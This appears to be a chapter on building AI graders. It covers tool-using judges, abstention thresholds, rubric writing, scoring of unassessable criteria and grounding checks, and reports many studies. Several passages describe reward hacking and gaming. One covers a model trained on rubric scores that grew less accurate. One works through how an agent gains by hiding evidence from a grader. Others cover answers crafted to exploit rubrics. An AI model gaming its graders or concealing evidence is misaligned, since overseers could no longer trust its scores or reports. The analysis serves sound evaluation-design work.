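You et al. describe two kinds of fact that a judge may need to look up. Some concern the state of a system, such as what a file or database contains after an agent finishes. Others are facts about the world that the judge doesn't know, such as whether a dosage in a medical report matches current prescribing information. A judge that can act may reread the file, query the database, repeat an important step or search the literature before it decides. It may follow a fixed list of checks or choose each one based on what it has found so far.

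*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. In its opening example, a judge checks an answer that gives 9 August 2025 as the release date of the latest version of a technical report. A judge without tools replies that it can't confirm the date. A judge with a browser opens the report's page, finds 19 September 2025 and marks the answer wrong.

The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories, which are records of what an agent did on a task. The tasks involve searching the web, changing files and databases, and editing documents, spreadsheets and slides. For all tasks except the web searches, Shi and colleagues replayed the agent's recorded actions to restore the system to the state the agent left it in, so the judge could inspect the result instead of relying on the record. Every task has a definite label of success or failure.

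With tools, GPT-5-mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on slides but under 2 on databases, where it reached only 67.3. That is a poor result if half the trajectories are successes, because a judge that called every trajectory a success would then score about 67.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a weaker model with tools can match the best models without them. Their figures partly support this. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, scored 75.1, below DeepSeek with tools but above GPT-5-mini with tools. These models date from late 2025, and today's would probably score higher both with and without tools.

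Letting DeepSeek look more often, by raising its interaction limit in steps from 1 to 32, improved its scores on all four kinds of task tested, mostly in the early steps. Longer thinking helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek did no better with its thinking mode on.

When You and colleagues compared five judges of this type on three existing benchmarks, the gains were uneven. On those benchmarks, the judges mostly had to pick which of two answers people would prefer, so they may often have had little to look up.

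### Searching and escalating under an error guarantee

A judge that searches for everything wastes money on cases it could already decide, and one that searches only when unsure needs a definition of "unsure". *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* defines it by measuring the judge's uncertainty and comparing it with set thresholds. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its uncertainty is below the first threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web, gives the judge the top three results and asks again. If the uncertainty is now below a second threshold, the new verdict stands. If not, the system withholds a verdict and flags the case for a person.

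The researchers set the thresholds using cases with known answers. They chose a target, such as at most 20% wrong among the verdicts that stand. For each pair of thresholds, they counted how many verdicts would stand and how many of those would be wrong, then calculated a 95% confidence upper limit on the true error rate. This limit is higher than the observed rate because a small sample can have unusually few errors by chance. Even with no errors, the sample would need 59 verdicts to bring the limit below 5%. The researchers kept the pair that let the most verdicts stand while holding the limit under the target.

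This avoids part of the difficulty with Chow's rule. The judge's uncertainty score doesn't have to be an accurate probability, because the researchers measure how often verdicts with a given score are wrong. If the score is a poor guide to errors, the system withholds more verdicts.

In tests of four judges on four sets of 2,000 questions, average error stayed at or below the target in every combination. Searching greatly increased the share of questions the judges could decide. With a target error of 20%, an 8-billion-parameter judge grading answers from the same model could decide 7% of the questions in one set from memory and 82% with search. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, the share rose from 5% to 74%.

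Asking the judge to reconsider its verdict without new evidence raised the HotpotQA figure only from 5% to 7%, as one would expect from two checks with the same blind spots. The figure rose to 74% when the researchers gave the judge search results, but much of that rise must have come from the change of prompt, because the search prompt alone, with the space for results left empty, raised the figure to 57%.

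The guarantee has several limits:

- A target of 20% is loose. At 5%, with the standard uncertainty score, no judge could decide more than 21% of the questions in any set, and most could decide almost none. With a score trained to predict its errors, one judge reached 71% on one set but at most 2% on the other three.
- The guarantee covers the average of the accepted verdicts. A batch that is 10% wrong overall can include verdicts that are little better than a coin toss, whereas the shop's rule requires 90% for each program.
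- It strictly applies to one pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Trying many pairs and keeping the best gives luck more chances. A stricter variant corrects for this, but it cut the 82% to 5% and the 74% to 30%. The correction is more cautious than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases.
- The "known" answers came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference. Any mistakes it made are part of the standard that the guarantee refers to.
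- A new judge, a new kind of question or a new model under test requires new thresholds.

### What a grader loses by going further

Two graders that search the live web on different days may see different evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its searches after about three months. Of all the distinct pages in the old and new top three results, an average of only 47% appeared in both for one set of questions, and 40% for the other. The error rates and the share of verdicts that stood hardly changed, but individual verdicts can change even when the averages don't, which matters to a developer whose model failed in March and would have passed in June. Shi and colleagues left out shopping and travel tasks because prices and pages change too quickly, and they warn that unstable connections can still affect their web tasks.

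Search can contaminate a verdict if the judge finds a published answer key or a page that merely repeats the claim under examination. In the three examples that *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* gives of search correcting a verdict, the first result stated the answer. That is a fair way to check trivia, but gains measured on such questions won't carry over to judging a delivery program, because no web page discusses whether the program is correct.

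Looking for more evidence can also take a grader outside its remit. If it is asked whether a source supports a summary and passes a statement because the web confirms it, it has answered a different question. Jurors are similarly barred from researching a defendant online, because neither side has had a chance to challenge what they find. A grader with access to a live system may also read private records or change something by accident, which is a good reason to give it a restored copy, as Shi and colleagues did for files and databases.

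A grader can keep most of the benefit by giving two verdicts. The first states what the designated evidence establishes, and the second reports what the grader found elsewhere, with the source and date. Anyone comparing models can use the first verdict, and anyone who wants to know whether the program works can use both. The second verdict is worth the extra work only when it could change what somebody does.

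### Why models guess

Many models will give a verdict when withholding one would do less harm. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare them to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn none, a student who isn't sure should always guess, because even a 10% chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average. Under the same scoring, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. Developers choose and tune models partly by such scores, so guessing persists.

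In a later version of the argument, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they reviewed ten influential benchmarks. Only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that was minimal. They also compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
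| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better. But if each wrong answer cancels a right one, o4-mini scores −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini −5.

They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L*, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is Chow's rule again. For the shop, withholding loses 1, so a right pass is 1 better than withholding and a wrong pass is 9 worse. *L* is therefore 9, and the threshold is 90%, as before.

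Stating the scoring rule improved the models' scores but left them too confident. The researchers told four leading models that declining would earn half the credit of a right answer, which creates the same incentive as losing one point for a wrong answer. Scored with that one-point penalty, every model improved, and GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models also declined more often as the credit for declining grew. But when that credit was raised to match penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. A builder who puts the shop's costs into a grader's prompt should therefore check that the verdicts reflect them.

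The same incentive exists in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that rewarding only right answers doesn't penalise guessing and often makes a model's confidence less accurate. It proposes having the model state its confidence and adding a score for how well that confidence matches the outcome.

These experiments concern models that answer questions, but the argument applies fairly directly to graders, because a grader tested only against yes-or-no labels also gains nothing by withholding a verdict.

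### A legal test with the right answer removed

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested a task close to grading, which is to decide what an earlier court case is being cited for. American judges often follow a citation with a short note in brackets stating the case's holding, or what the court decided. The CaseHOLD dataset removes the note and offers five holdings, one of which is right. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings applied. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he also replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, making "none" the correct answer.

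Six generative models still chose one of the holdings in 38% to 86% of those questions, even though every question included the option to withhold. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did so most often, but Claude Haiku 5.5 was close behind at 81%. In one question about the remedy a court could grant, all six chose the same wrong holding.

These were mostly small, cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do better. The right authority can also be missing for reasons other than a similar-looking substitute, because a case may have been overruled or may never have existed.

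Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a holding in 30% of the questions that had no right one. But it also answered "none" in 26% of the questions that did have a right one, while every generative model did so in fewer than 8%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Because the models return probabilities, a law firm can set its own threshold for "none", much as the shop does. The probabilities still need checking, since Demir cites an audit in which Jev's confidence sometimes stayed high when it had no relevant information.

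Requiring two models to agree reduced wrong citations but increased needless reviews. Alone, Gemini cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of questions. Demir then accepted its answer only when a decision model called pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent everything else to a person. Wrong citations fell to 9.4%, but needless reviews, where a person had to check even though the right holding was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. In about half of Gemini's errors, pplx-decider made the same mistake, another example of the models' shared blind spot.

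The second model removed 9.0 wrong citations per hundred questions and added 9.7 needless reviews. It is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a needless review. That seems very likely when courts fine lawyers for wrong citations. If a wrong citation costs ten times as much, the best policy for most pairs of models sends over half of all questions to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no measured value for this cost ratio in legal research, so each firm has to estimate its own.

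## Writing rubric criteria that the available evidence can decide

Graders often have to withhold a verdict because their evidence could never settle the question they were given. The person who writes the question can prevent this. In AI grading, the questions often come as a rubric, which is a list of (often weighted) criteria for scoring a piece of work. The criteria for a travel agent program might be whether it found a flight on the right date, kept to the budget, explained the baggage rules and booked the seat. The grader decides whether the work meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

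Before adding a criterion, its author should answer three questions:

1. What evidence would show that the work meets it?
2. What evidence would show that the work doesn't meet it?
3. Will the grader see that evidence?

Whether the evidence can show that a criterion was met and whether it can show that the criterion was not met are separate questions, because evidence can often show only one of the two. Take the criterion "the agent never opened the password file". A grader with only part of the log can fail the agent if that part shows it opening the file, but can never pass it, because the agent may have opened the file in the missing part.

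If the grader won't see the evidence, the author can supply it or narrow the criterion to something the grader can see.

### Three criteria that need rewriting

| Criterion | Evidence that it is met | Evidence that it is unmet | What the grader has | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent booked the flight | A reservation in the database | No such reservation | The agent's last message | The database holds a confirmed reservation for this passenger, flight and date |
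| The report uses the most up-to-date information | A match with the latest published figure | A newer figure elsewhere | The report | The report gives unemployment as 4.3%, the figure published on 5 June |
| The answer is helpful, factual and clear | Agreement with the shop's returns policy | A conflict with the policy | The answer | The only return period the answer gives for electronics is 30 days |

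The flight example comes from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the agent finishes. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked" whether or not the booking went through, so the message is evidence of a booking but not proof. The rewritten criterion is about the outcome, and a short program can check it by querying the database. WebArena, a test of agents that use a browser, similarly checks that an order exists in the shop's system, not just that the confirmation page appeared.

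If the grader can't query the database, the rubric can use a narrower criterion, such as "the booking tool returned a confirmation number". The grader can check that in the transcript, and the number is better evidence than the closing message because it came from the airline's system. It is still a proxy, since the airline might have cancelled the reservation afterwards.

The second criterion has no fixed answer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of a requirement that nobody can verify unless the rubric fixes a source or a date. The rewritten version (with an invented figure) contains the fact the grader needs. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a criterion self-contained, but somebody has to update it when the next figure comes out.

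The third is adapted from an example in *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), in which a shop accepts returned electronics within 30 days and a fluent answer promises 60. A judge told to reward answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" may give this one a high score. The original criterion also combines three requirements, which can lead a judge to credit an answer that meets only some of them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which a model wrongly credited an answer with meeting a criterion. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the model accepted an answer with only one. So helpfulness and clarity, if they matter, should have their own criteria.

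A concretely worded criterion can still depend on evidence the grader can't see. In *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend replacing "demonstrates excellent research" with "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources". The new criterion is much clearer, but a judge that reads only the report can count the references without knowing whether the sources were peer-reviewed, or even whether they exist.

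Overlapping criteria cause grading disagreements even when all the evidence is visible. Rao and Callison-Burch had a model grade chemistry exams using a rubric with separate criteria for explaining a relationship fully and partially. On the "partially" criterion, the model agreed with the human graders on only 5 of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit where they hadn't. This is probably because a full explanation also contains a partial one, and the human graders meant "partially but not fully". If so, adding "but not fully" to the criterion would remove the ambiguity.

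### When the transcript is the better evidence

Some criteria require evidence beyond the outcome. Suppose a support agent must check a customer's identity before issuing a refund. The database can show that the refund went through, but the entry would be the same if the agent had skipped the check. The transcript shows whether the check took place. Anthropic's sample rubric for a refund therefore uses several graders. One program checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, another looks for the identity check among the agent's tool calls, and a model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result.

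The guide warns against using the transcript to enforce an exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that nobody anticipated. Outcome checks can also be too rigid. On one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but it failed because the test expected something else. On another benchmark, the same model's score rose from 42% to 95% after engineers fixed faults that included a grader rejecting "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The engineers also gave the model a less restrictive set of tools, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from fixing the grading errors.

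Anthropic suggests that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a task. This check also works for a single criterion, but the experts should see only the evidence available to the grader. Two travel agents with access to the database would agree about the flight, but their agreement doesn't show that a grader could reach a verdict from the message alone.

### Pass, fail or cannot assess

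Even when a criterion is well written, the grader may not receive the evidence needed to apply it, because the database was offline or an attachment didn't load. Designers handle this in two main ways.

The first is to allow only PASS or FAIL. Yang and colleagues tell their verifier to return FAIL when an answer doesn't satisfy the criterion, "including when required content is missing". This is right for their criteria, which are about the answer itself, because the verifier has the whole answer and can check whether it gives, for example, a return period. But missing content is different from missing evidence. If the criterion is that the agent booked the flight and the grader can't reach the database, a FAIL means only that the grader couldn't tell whether the agent booked it.

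The second design adds a third verdict. Anthropic recommends letting a model grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't have to invent a verdict. Autorubric has a built-in CANNOT_ASSESS verdict. Its default instructions tell the judge to use this verdict rarely, for cases such as missing attachments or garbled text, and not when the judge can make a reasonable inference.

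That last condition can defeat the purpose. A judge following the default instructions could reasonably infer from "Your flight has been booked" that the flight is booked, and mark the criterion as met. A builder who wants proof should add that an agent's own report does not establish an outcome. The builder should then test the grader on cases with the evidence removed, because models in both the Colorado benefit cases and the legal citation test gave firm answers when they could have withheld one.

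### How an unassessed criterion affects the score

Autorubric offers four ways to score a criterion that the judge could not assess. Suppose the travel rubric has these results:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Found a flight on the right date | 3 | Met |
| Kept to the budget | 2 | Met |
| Explained the baggage rules | 2 | Unmet |
| Booked the seat | 3 | Cannot assess |

The agent has earned 5 points out of a possible 10, with 3 undecided.

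- SKIP, the default, leaves the criterion out of the total. The score is 5/7, or 71%.
- ZERO gives no credit but keeps the criterion in the total. The score is 5/10, or 50%.
- PARTIAL gives some of the credit. With half credit, the score is 6.5/10, or 65%.
- FAIL treats the criterion as failed, which here also gives 50%.

If the grader could see the database, the score would be 80% if the agent had booked the seat and 50% if it hadn't. If *p* is the probability that it had, the expected score is 50 + 30*p*. Each treatment amounts to a guess about *p*. ZERO sets it to 0, PARTIAL to 0.5, and SKIP to 0.71, the agent's score on everything else. None of these guesses is based on evidence about bookings. If past checks had shown that agents sending this message had made the booking 90% of the time, the best estimate would be 77%. When the grader can't assess several criteria, reporting the range,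 here 50% to 80%, is more informative than reporting any single figure.

The treatments also differ in whether they reward an agent for hiding evidence. Under SKIP, an agent that failed to book the seat scores 50% if the grader finds out and 71% if it doesn't. An agent with a 60% chance of having booked the seat would average 68% by showing the evidence and get 71% by hiding it, so hiding it helps even when the agent isn't sure that it failed. In the extreme case, an agent that shows only that it found the right flight, and leaves the other three criteria unassessable, scores 100%. PARTIAL has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because half credit is better than a failure. Under ZERO, hiding evidence never raises the score.

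But under ZERO, an agent loses credit for problems it didn't cause. If the grader's connection to the database failed, 50% understates the work of every agent that did book the seat. The choice should depend on who was responsible for supplying the evidence. If the agent was, it bears the burden of proof and should get no credit for the criterion. If the grading system lost the evidence, the builder should restore it and grade again, and until then SKIP or a range is fairer.

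ZERO can be too lenient when a criterion describes a fault. Rubrics may include negative weights, for example −3 if the agent charged the card twice. If the grader can't see the card statement, counting this criterion as zero leaves the score at 50%, while applying the penalty would reduce it to 20%. The builder therefore has to set separate rules for missing evidence of good work and missing evidence of harm.

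Some criteria are too important to average with the others. If an agent explains the baggage rules well but never books the customer's flight, the explanation shouldn't make up for the missing booking. Anthropic notes that a task can require every grader to pass, or combine required checks with weighted ones. If booking the seat is required and the grader can't assess it, the overall verdict should also be withheld, regardless of the other scores.

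### How accurately models check clear criteria

Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench, a benchmark that measures how well models check long pieces of work against single criteria. It has 2,458 cases, each consisting of an AI agent's output, one criterion and a human label of met or unmet. In 1,615 cases, the output is a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word). In the other 843, it is the record of a coding agent's work, averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people separately labelled every case and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

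The researchers tested 18 models available in spring 2026 and measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. Guessing scores 50 on this measure.

| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Weakest model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 51.6 | 61.7 |

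The best models were about as accurate as the people. But if a judge is right on 95% of criteria and its errors are independent, it has about a 51% chance of giving at least one wrong verdict on a report graded on 14 criteria. One wrong verdict may barely affect an average score, but it can change the result if the report has to pass every criterion.

Peng and colleagues found that judges made two common mistakes, accepting work that met only part of a criterion and demanding something that the criterion didn't require. In one example, an agent had a secret instruction not to reveal passwords and keys, and the criterion was that it shouldn't disclose its instructions. The agent refused to reveal a key but disclosed the instruction by explaining that a rule prevented it. The judge passed the agent for protecting the key, which was a different requirement.

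Checking several criteria in one call saves money but can reduce accuracy. On the coding records, every model tested did worse when it judged four or five criteria together, often by more than ten points. The effect on research reports was small and mixed. This supports Anthropic's advice to give each aspect of a task its own judge, at least for long records. Repeating a judgement and taking the majority verdict also helped, but the gains mostly stopped after three to five votes, because all the votes come from the same model and tend to miss the same things.

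Adding a different model is more promising, since on average only 16% to 21% of the errors made by three leading models overlapped. But the added model has to be accurate. When Rao and Callison-Burch combined three models in a test of chatbot grading, the panel chose the exact label 57.1% of the time, while its best member alone did so 60.4% of the time. Another member was right only 19.4% of the time.

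RuVerBench leaves out the cases that matter most here, because the researchers removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable and required a yes or no on the rest. The scores therefore show how well models read evidence that is present, but not what the same models would do with the agent's booking message and no database.

### When every verdict is right and the answer is still wrong

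A rubric can consist entirely of clear, decidable criteria and still miss what its author wanted to know. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical questions, with rubric scores as the reward. The scoring model was fairly accurate, agreeing with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria. After training, the same panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

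After training, the model's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on whether the answer was correct or avoided something undesirable. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second.

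The panel's preference without the rubrics isn't definitive either, since the judges were models, not doctors. The researchers also trained only one model in each setting and didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem. But all three judges had the same overall preference, and the number of incorrect claims rose as the answers grew longer. At the very least, a high rubric score was poor evidence that people should prefer the trained model. A later section covers how training magnifies such gaps.

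This result shows a risk in the three-question check. A grader can see from the text whether an answer mentions a side effect, but needs outside evidence to tell whether the stated dose is correct. An author who deletes every criterion the grader can't decide may end up with a rubric that rewards mentioning things, whether or not they are true. It is safer to keep "the dose is correct" in the rubric and give the grader the prescribing information, or mark the criterion as unassessed if that isn't possible.

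Judges can agree on scores even when a rubric leaves out something important. Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from several sources by having one model write answers designed to score well while violating a criterion's purpose. A second model scored the answers, and a third, which didn't see the scores, decided whether each high-scoring answer was a real exploit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, judges using one set of rubrics reached 0.56, yet 52% of the attacks on that set succeeded. Judges using another set reached only 0.32, but fewer attacks succeeded (30%). These success rates are approximate because human reviewers checked a sample of the exploits the third model reported and confirmed only about 73% of them.

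A more direct test is to try to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. Yang and colleagues automated this. One model writes such an answer, and a second confirms, without seeing the rubric, that the answer has a serious fault. A third then revises the rubric to catch the fault, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. In a simple example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

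Graders using rubrics repaired this way picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of questions, compared with 70.1% using the original rubrics. The improvement didn't come from making the rubrics much longer, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.4 to 4.7. When the first model described a possible fault without writing an answer that contained it, accuracy was only 71.7%. An author working by hand should therefore write out the whole bad answer and grade it, much as the earlier evidence check requires two concrete situations that fit the same evidence.

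## Checking whether a text is supported by its source

Many rubrics require every statement in an answer to agree with a given document, such as a contract that a model summarised or a help page that a chatbot used. Developers call the test for this a grounding check. The grader has both the answer and the document, so it should be able to judge the answer without looking anything up.

A typical check has four steps:

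1. Split the text into single claims, leaving out opinions and questions.
2. Pair each claim with the passages of the source that bear on it.
3. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
4. Combine the labels into a score or a verdict on the whole text.

### A worked example

Suppose a customer asks the online shop's chatbot about delivery. The chatbot is supposed to answer from the shop's delivery page, and it replies, "Standard delivery costs £4. Delivery is free on orders over £40. You can track your parcel online. Orders placed before noon leave the same day and arrive the next morning."

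The last sentence makes two claims, so the check splits it:

| Claim | On the delivery page | Label | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard delivery costs £4 | £4 | Supported | False, because the price rose to £5 last week |
| Delivery is free on orders over £40 | Free over £50 | Contradicted | False |
| Customers can track parcels online | Nothing | Not addressed | True |
| Orders placed before noon leave the same day | The same | Supported | True |
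| Orders placed before noon arrive the next morning | Nothing | Not addressed | False, because most take two days |

Two of the five claims have support and two are true, but only one is both.

A grader that labelled whole sentences would need another label for the last one, because the page covers only half of it. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) calls this "partial support". Its example is the claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, paired with a passage that only calls him the CEO. Splitting the sentence is more useful to whoever has to correct it, because it shows which part lacks a source.

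The same five labels can produce very different scores. The page supports 40% of all the claims, but 67% of the claims it addresses. If a single unsupported claim fails the whole text, the reply fails. The percentage also depends on how finely the grader splits the text. If the grader had extracted one more claim, "the shop offers standard delivery", the score would rise from 40% to 50% without any change to the reply. An all-or-nothing rule is less sensitive to how the text is split.

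If the chatbot changed £40 to £50 and removed the two claims that the page doesn't address, its reply would pass but still quote the wrong price. A pass means only that the text agrees with this source, so checking whether the text is true takes other evidence. A pass also doesn't mean that the text is complete. A reply that mentioned only same-day dispatch would pass even if the customer had asked about the price. And the chatbot may never have used the page, since a model can answer from memory and happen to agree with it.

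### From FActScore to FACTS Grounding

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) traces the claim-by-claim method to FActScore, a 2023 system that labelled each claim as supported or not supported by Wikipedia. In 2024, SAFE extended the search for evidence to Google. VeriScore, from the same year, kept only verifiable claims and used three labels to separate claims the evidence contradicted from those it didn't settle. A faster successor went back to two labels in 2025.

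Early checkers missed many errors. Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 661 factual claims from 94 ChatGPT answers, then ran several checkers on them. The best, which combined GPT-4 with Google search, scored an F1 of only 63 out of 100 at identifying false claims.

FACTS Grounding, a public leaderboard from Google, judges each response as a whole. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. A response passes only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. A vague answer could easily meet that standard, so a second check disqualifies responses that don't address the request. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the model replies that the company "faced challenges". The financial report supports that reply,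 but the reply doesn't give any of the reasons the user asked for.

### How accurate the checkers are

Models still need checking. The company Vectara tests how often they hallucinate when summarising a supplied source. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the rates in October 2026 ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google.

The checkers are a good deal less reliable than a leaderboard score might suggest. The second version of FACTS Grounding, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), averages the verdicts of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The researchers tested both on 320 responses that people had rated. The published precision and recall imply these errors:

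| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 (51%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 (32%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

A pass from GPT-5 therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, and one from Gemini about 1.6. Both passes are weaker evidence than the delivery program's forty tests, which had a ratio of 3.2. A judge that passed every response would have been right 79% of the time, more often than either model. Newer models would probably do better, and some of the apparent errors may be mistakes by the human raters. Averaged over many responses, such judges' verdicts may still rank models usefully, but a single pass is only weak evidence that a particular response is supported.

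False alarms matter more as the models that write the responses improve. If only 10% of responses were ungrounded and GPT-5 kept the error rates in the table, about 78% of the responses it failed would be grounded.

The wording of the judge's instructions greatly affects its verdicts. For the first version of the leaderboard, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on each of three older models. GPT-4o passed 32% of ungrounded responses with the prompt they chose for it and 98% with the worst prompt.

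Running a leading model on every claim is expensive, so some developers train small models to check claims instead. One well-known example is MiniCheck, whose 7-billion-parameter version was trained on about 35,000 examples. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) compared it with 12 general models on 1,590 cases from 14 benchmarks. MiniCheck had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) of 81.2, while OpenAI's o1, given nine solved examples, scored 88.7.

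Most of that gap came from claims that require several steps of reasoning. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. On scientific claims, the scores were closer, at 89.8 and 93.2. Training data can close part of the gap. When Seo and colleagues added 25,200 artificial examples that required combining documents, the CoverBench score of another small model rose from 58.5 to 66.0.

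Small differences between checkers' scores may mean little, because the benchmarks contain errors. Seo and colleagues started with 1,749 cases and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among the nine models they ranked.

A general-purpose model can judge more accurately when it checks a text claim by claim. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes a judge that the job site Indeed uses to check AI-written text against sources such as résumés. GPT-4.1-mini was right 80.5% of the time when it gave one overall verdict on whether the text attributed facts correctly, and 88.1% of the time when it was prompted to extract the claims and check each one.

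### Why "not mentioned" turns into "false"

Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. They checked a random sample against Wikipedia, taking up to ten claims from each article whose subject Wikipedia covered. On average, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and didn't settle 30.5%. Counting every unsupported claim as false would give an error rate of about 32%, not 1.2%.

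Their prompt forbids that step. The judge may answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with the claim. If the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim, the verdict is "insufficient". For example, evidence that a school opened in 1850 refutes the claim that it opened in 1920, but evidence that the school is in Paris and teaches art is insufficient. The researchers explain that without this rule, a judge confuses missing evidence with contradiction, and so counts too many claims as false and hides the difference between an error and a gap in the evidence.

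The rule didn't eliminate the problem. A program also searched the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed "refuted" to "insufficient" when it found one. It changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. A person who reviewed 33 verdicts of each kind agreed with 82% of the "refuted" ones, 88% of the "supported" ones and 94% of the "insufficient" ones.

Factcheck-Bench shows that treating undecided claims as false can be wrong more often than right. Annotators couldn't decide 222 of 661 claims from the passages that a search program had collected. After searching by hand, they found that 125 of the 222 were true and 76 were false, and they still couldn't decide the other 21.

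Sometimes the labels cause the confusion. Seo and colleagues, following a common practice, label both contradicted and unaddressed claims "not attributable". That is harmless if the only question is whether the source supports the claim, but a reader can't tell which problem the checker found. MLflow's *RetrievalGroundedness judge*, a tool for checking AI answers, returns "no" if a response "contains hallucinations", and its documentation uses that word for statements that lack support. Indeed's judge can label a claim FABRICATED, although a footnote explains that this means only that the source doesn't support it. A shop manager who saw that label on the tracking claim might conclude that the chatbot had invented a service that exists.

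A fact's absence from the source counts against a claim if the source would almost certainly have included it, as a complete register would. A builder who has such a source should say so in the grader's instructions.

### Claims that lose their context

Splitting a text into claims can create some that nobody can check. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Canada that ends "it does not have a king". To be checked on its own, that claim needs "Canada" in place of "it". The missing context is less obvious in a later sentence, which states that Queen Elizabeth II was also queen of "15 other" Commonwealth realms. Without the earlier sentence, the grader can't tell that Canada is the country left out of the 15, so the claim has to name Canada.

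Such claims are common in the benchmarks. Seo and colleagues asked a model to read each statement without its document and discarded about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", in which "this" could refer to anything.

Splitting a statement into separate claims can also remove the part that is wrong. Suppose a summary states that a parcel was late because of a strike. If the grader checks only "the parcel was late" and "there was a strike", both can pass even if, according to the source, a wrong address caused the delay. Similarly, the claim "orders leave the same day" omits the condition that the customer must order before noon.

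To avoid this, each claim should keep its subject, date and conditions, and any cause or comparison should be a separate claim. The grader should also get the original sentence with each claim, so that it can detect when the split has changed the meaning.

### Graders that fill gaps from memory

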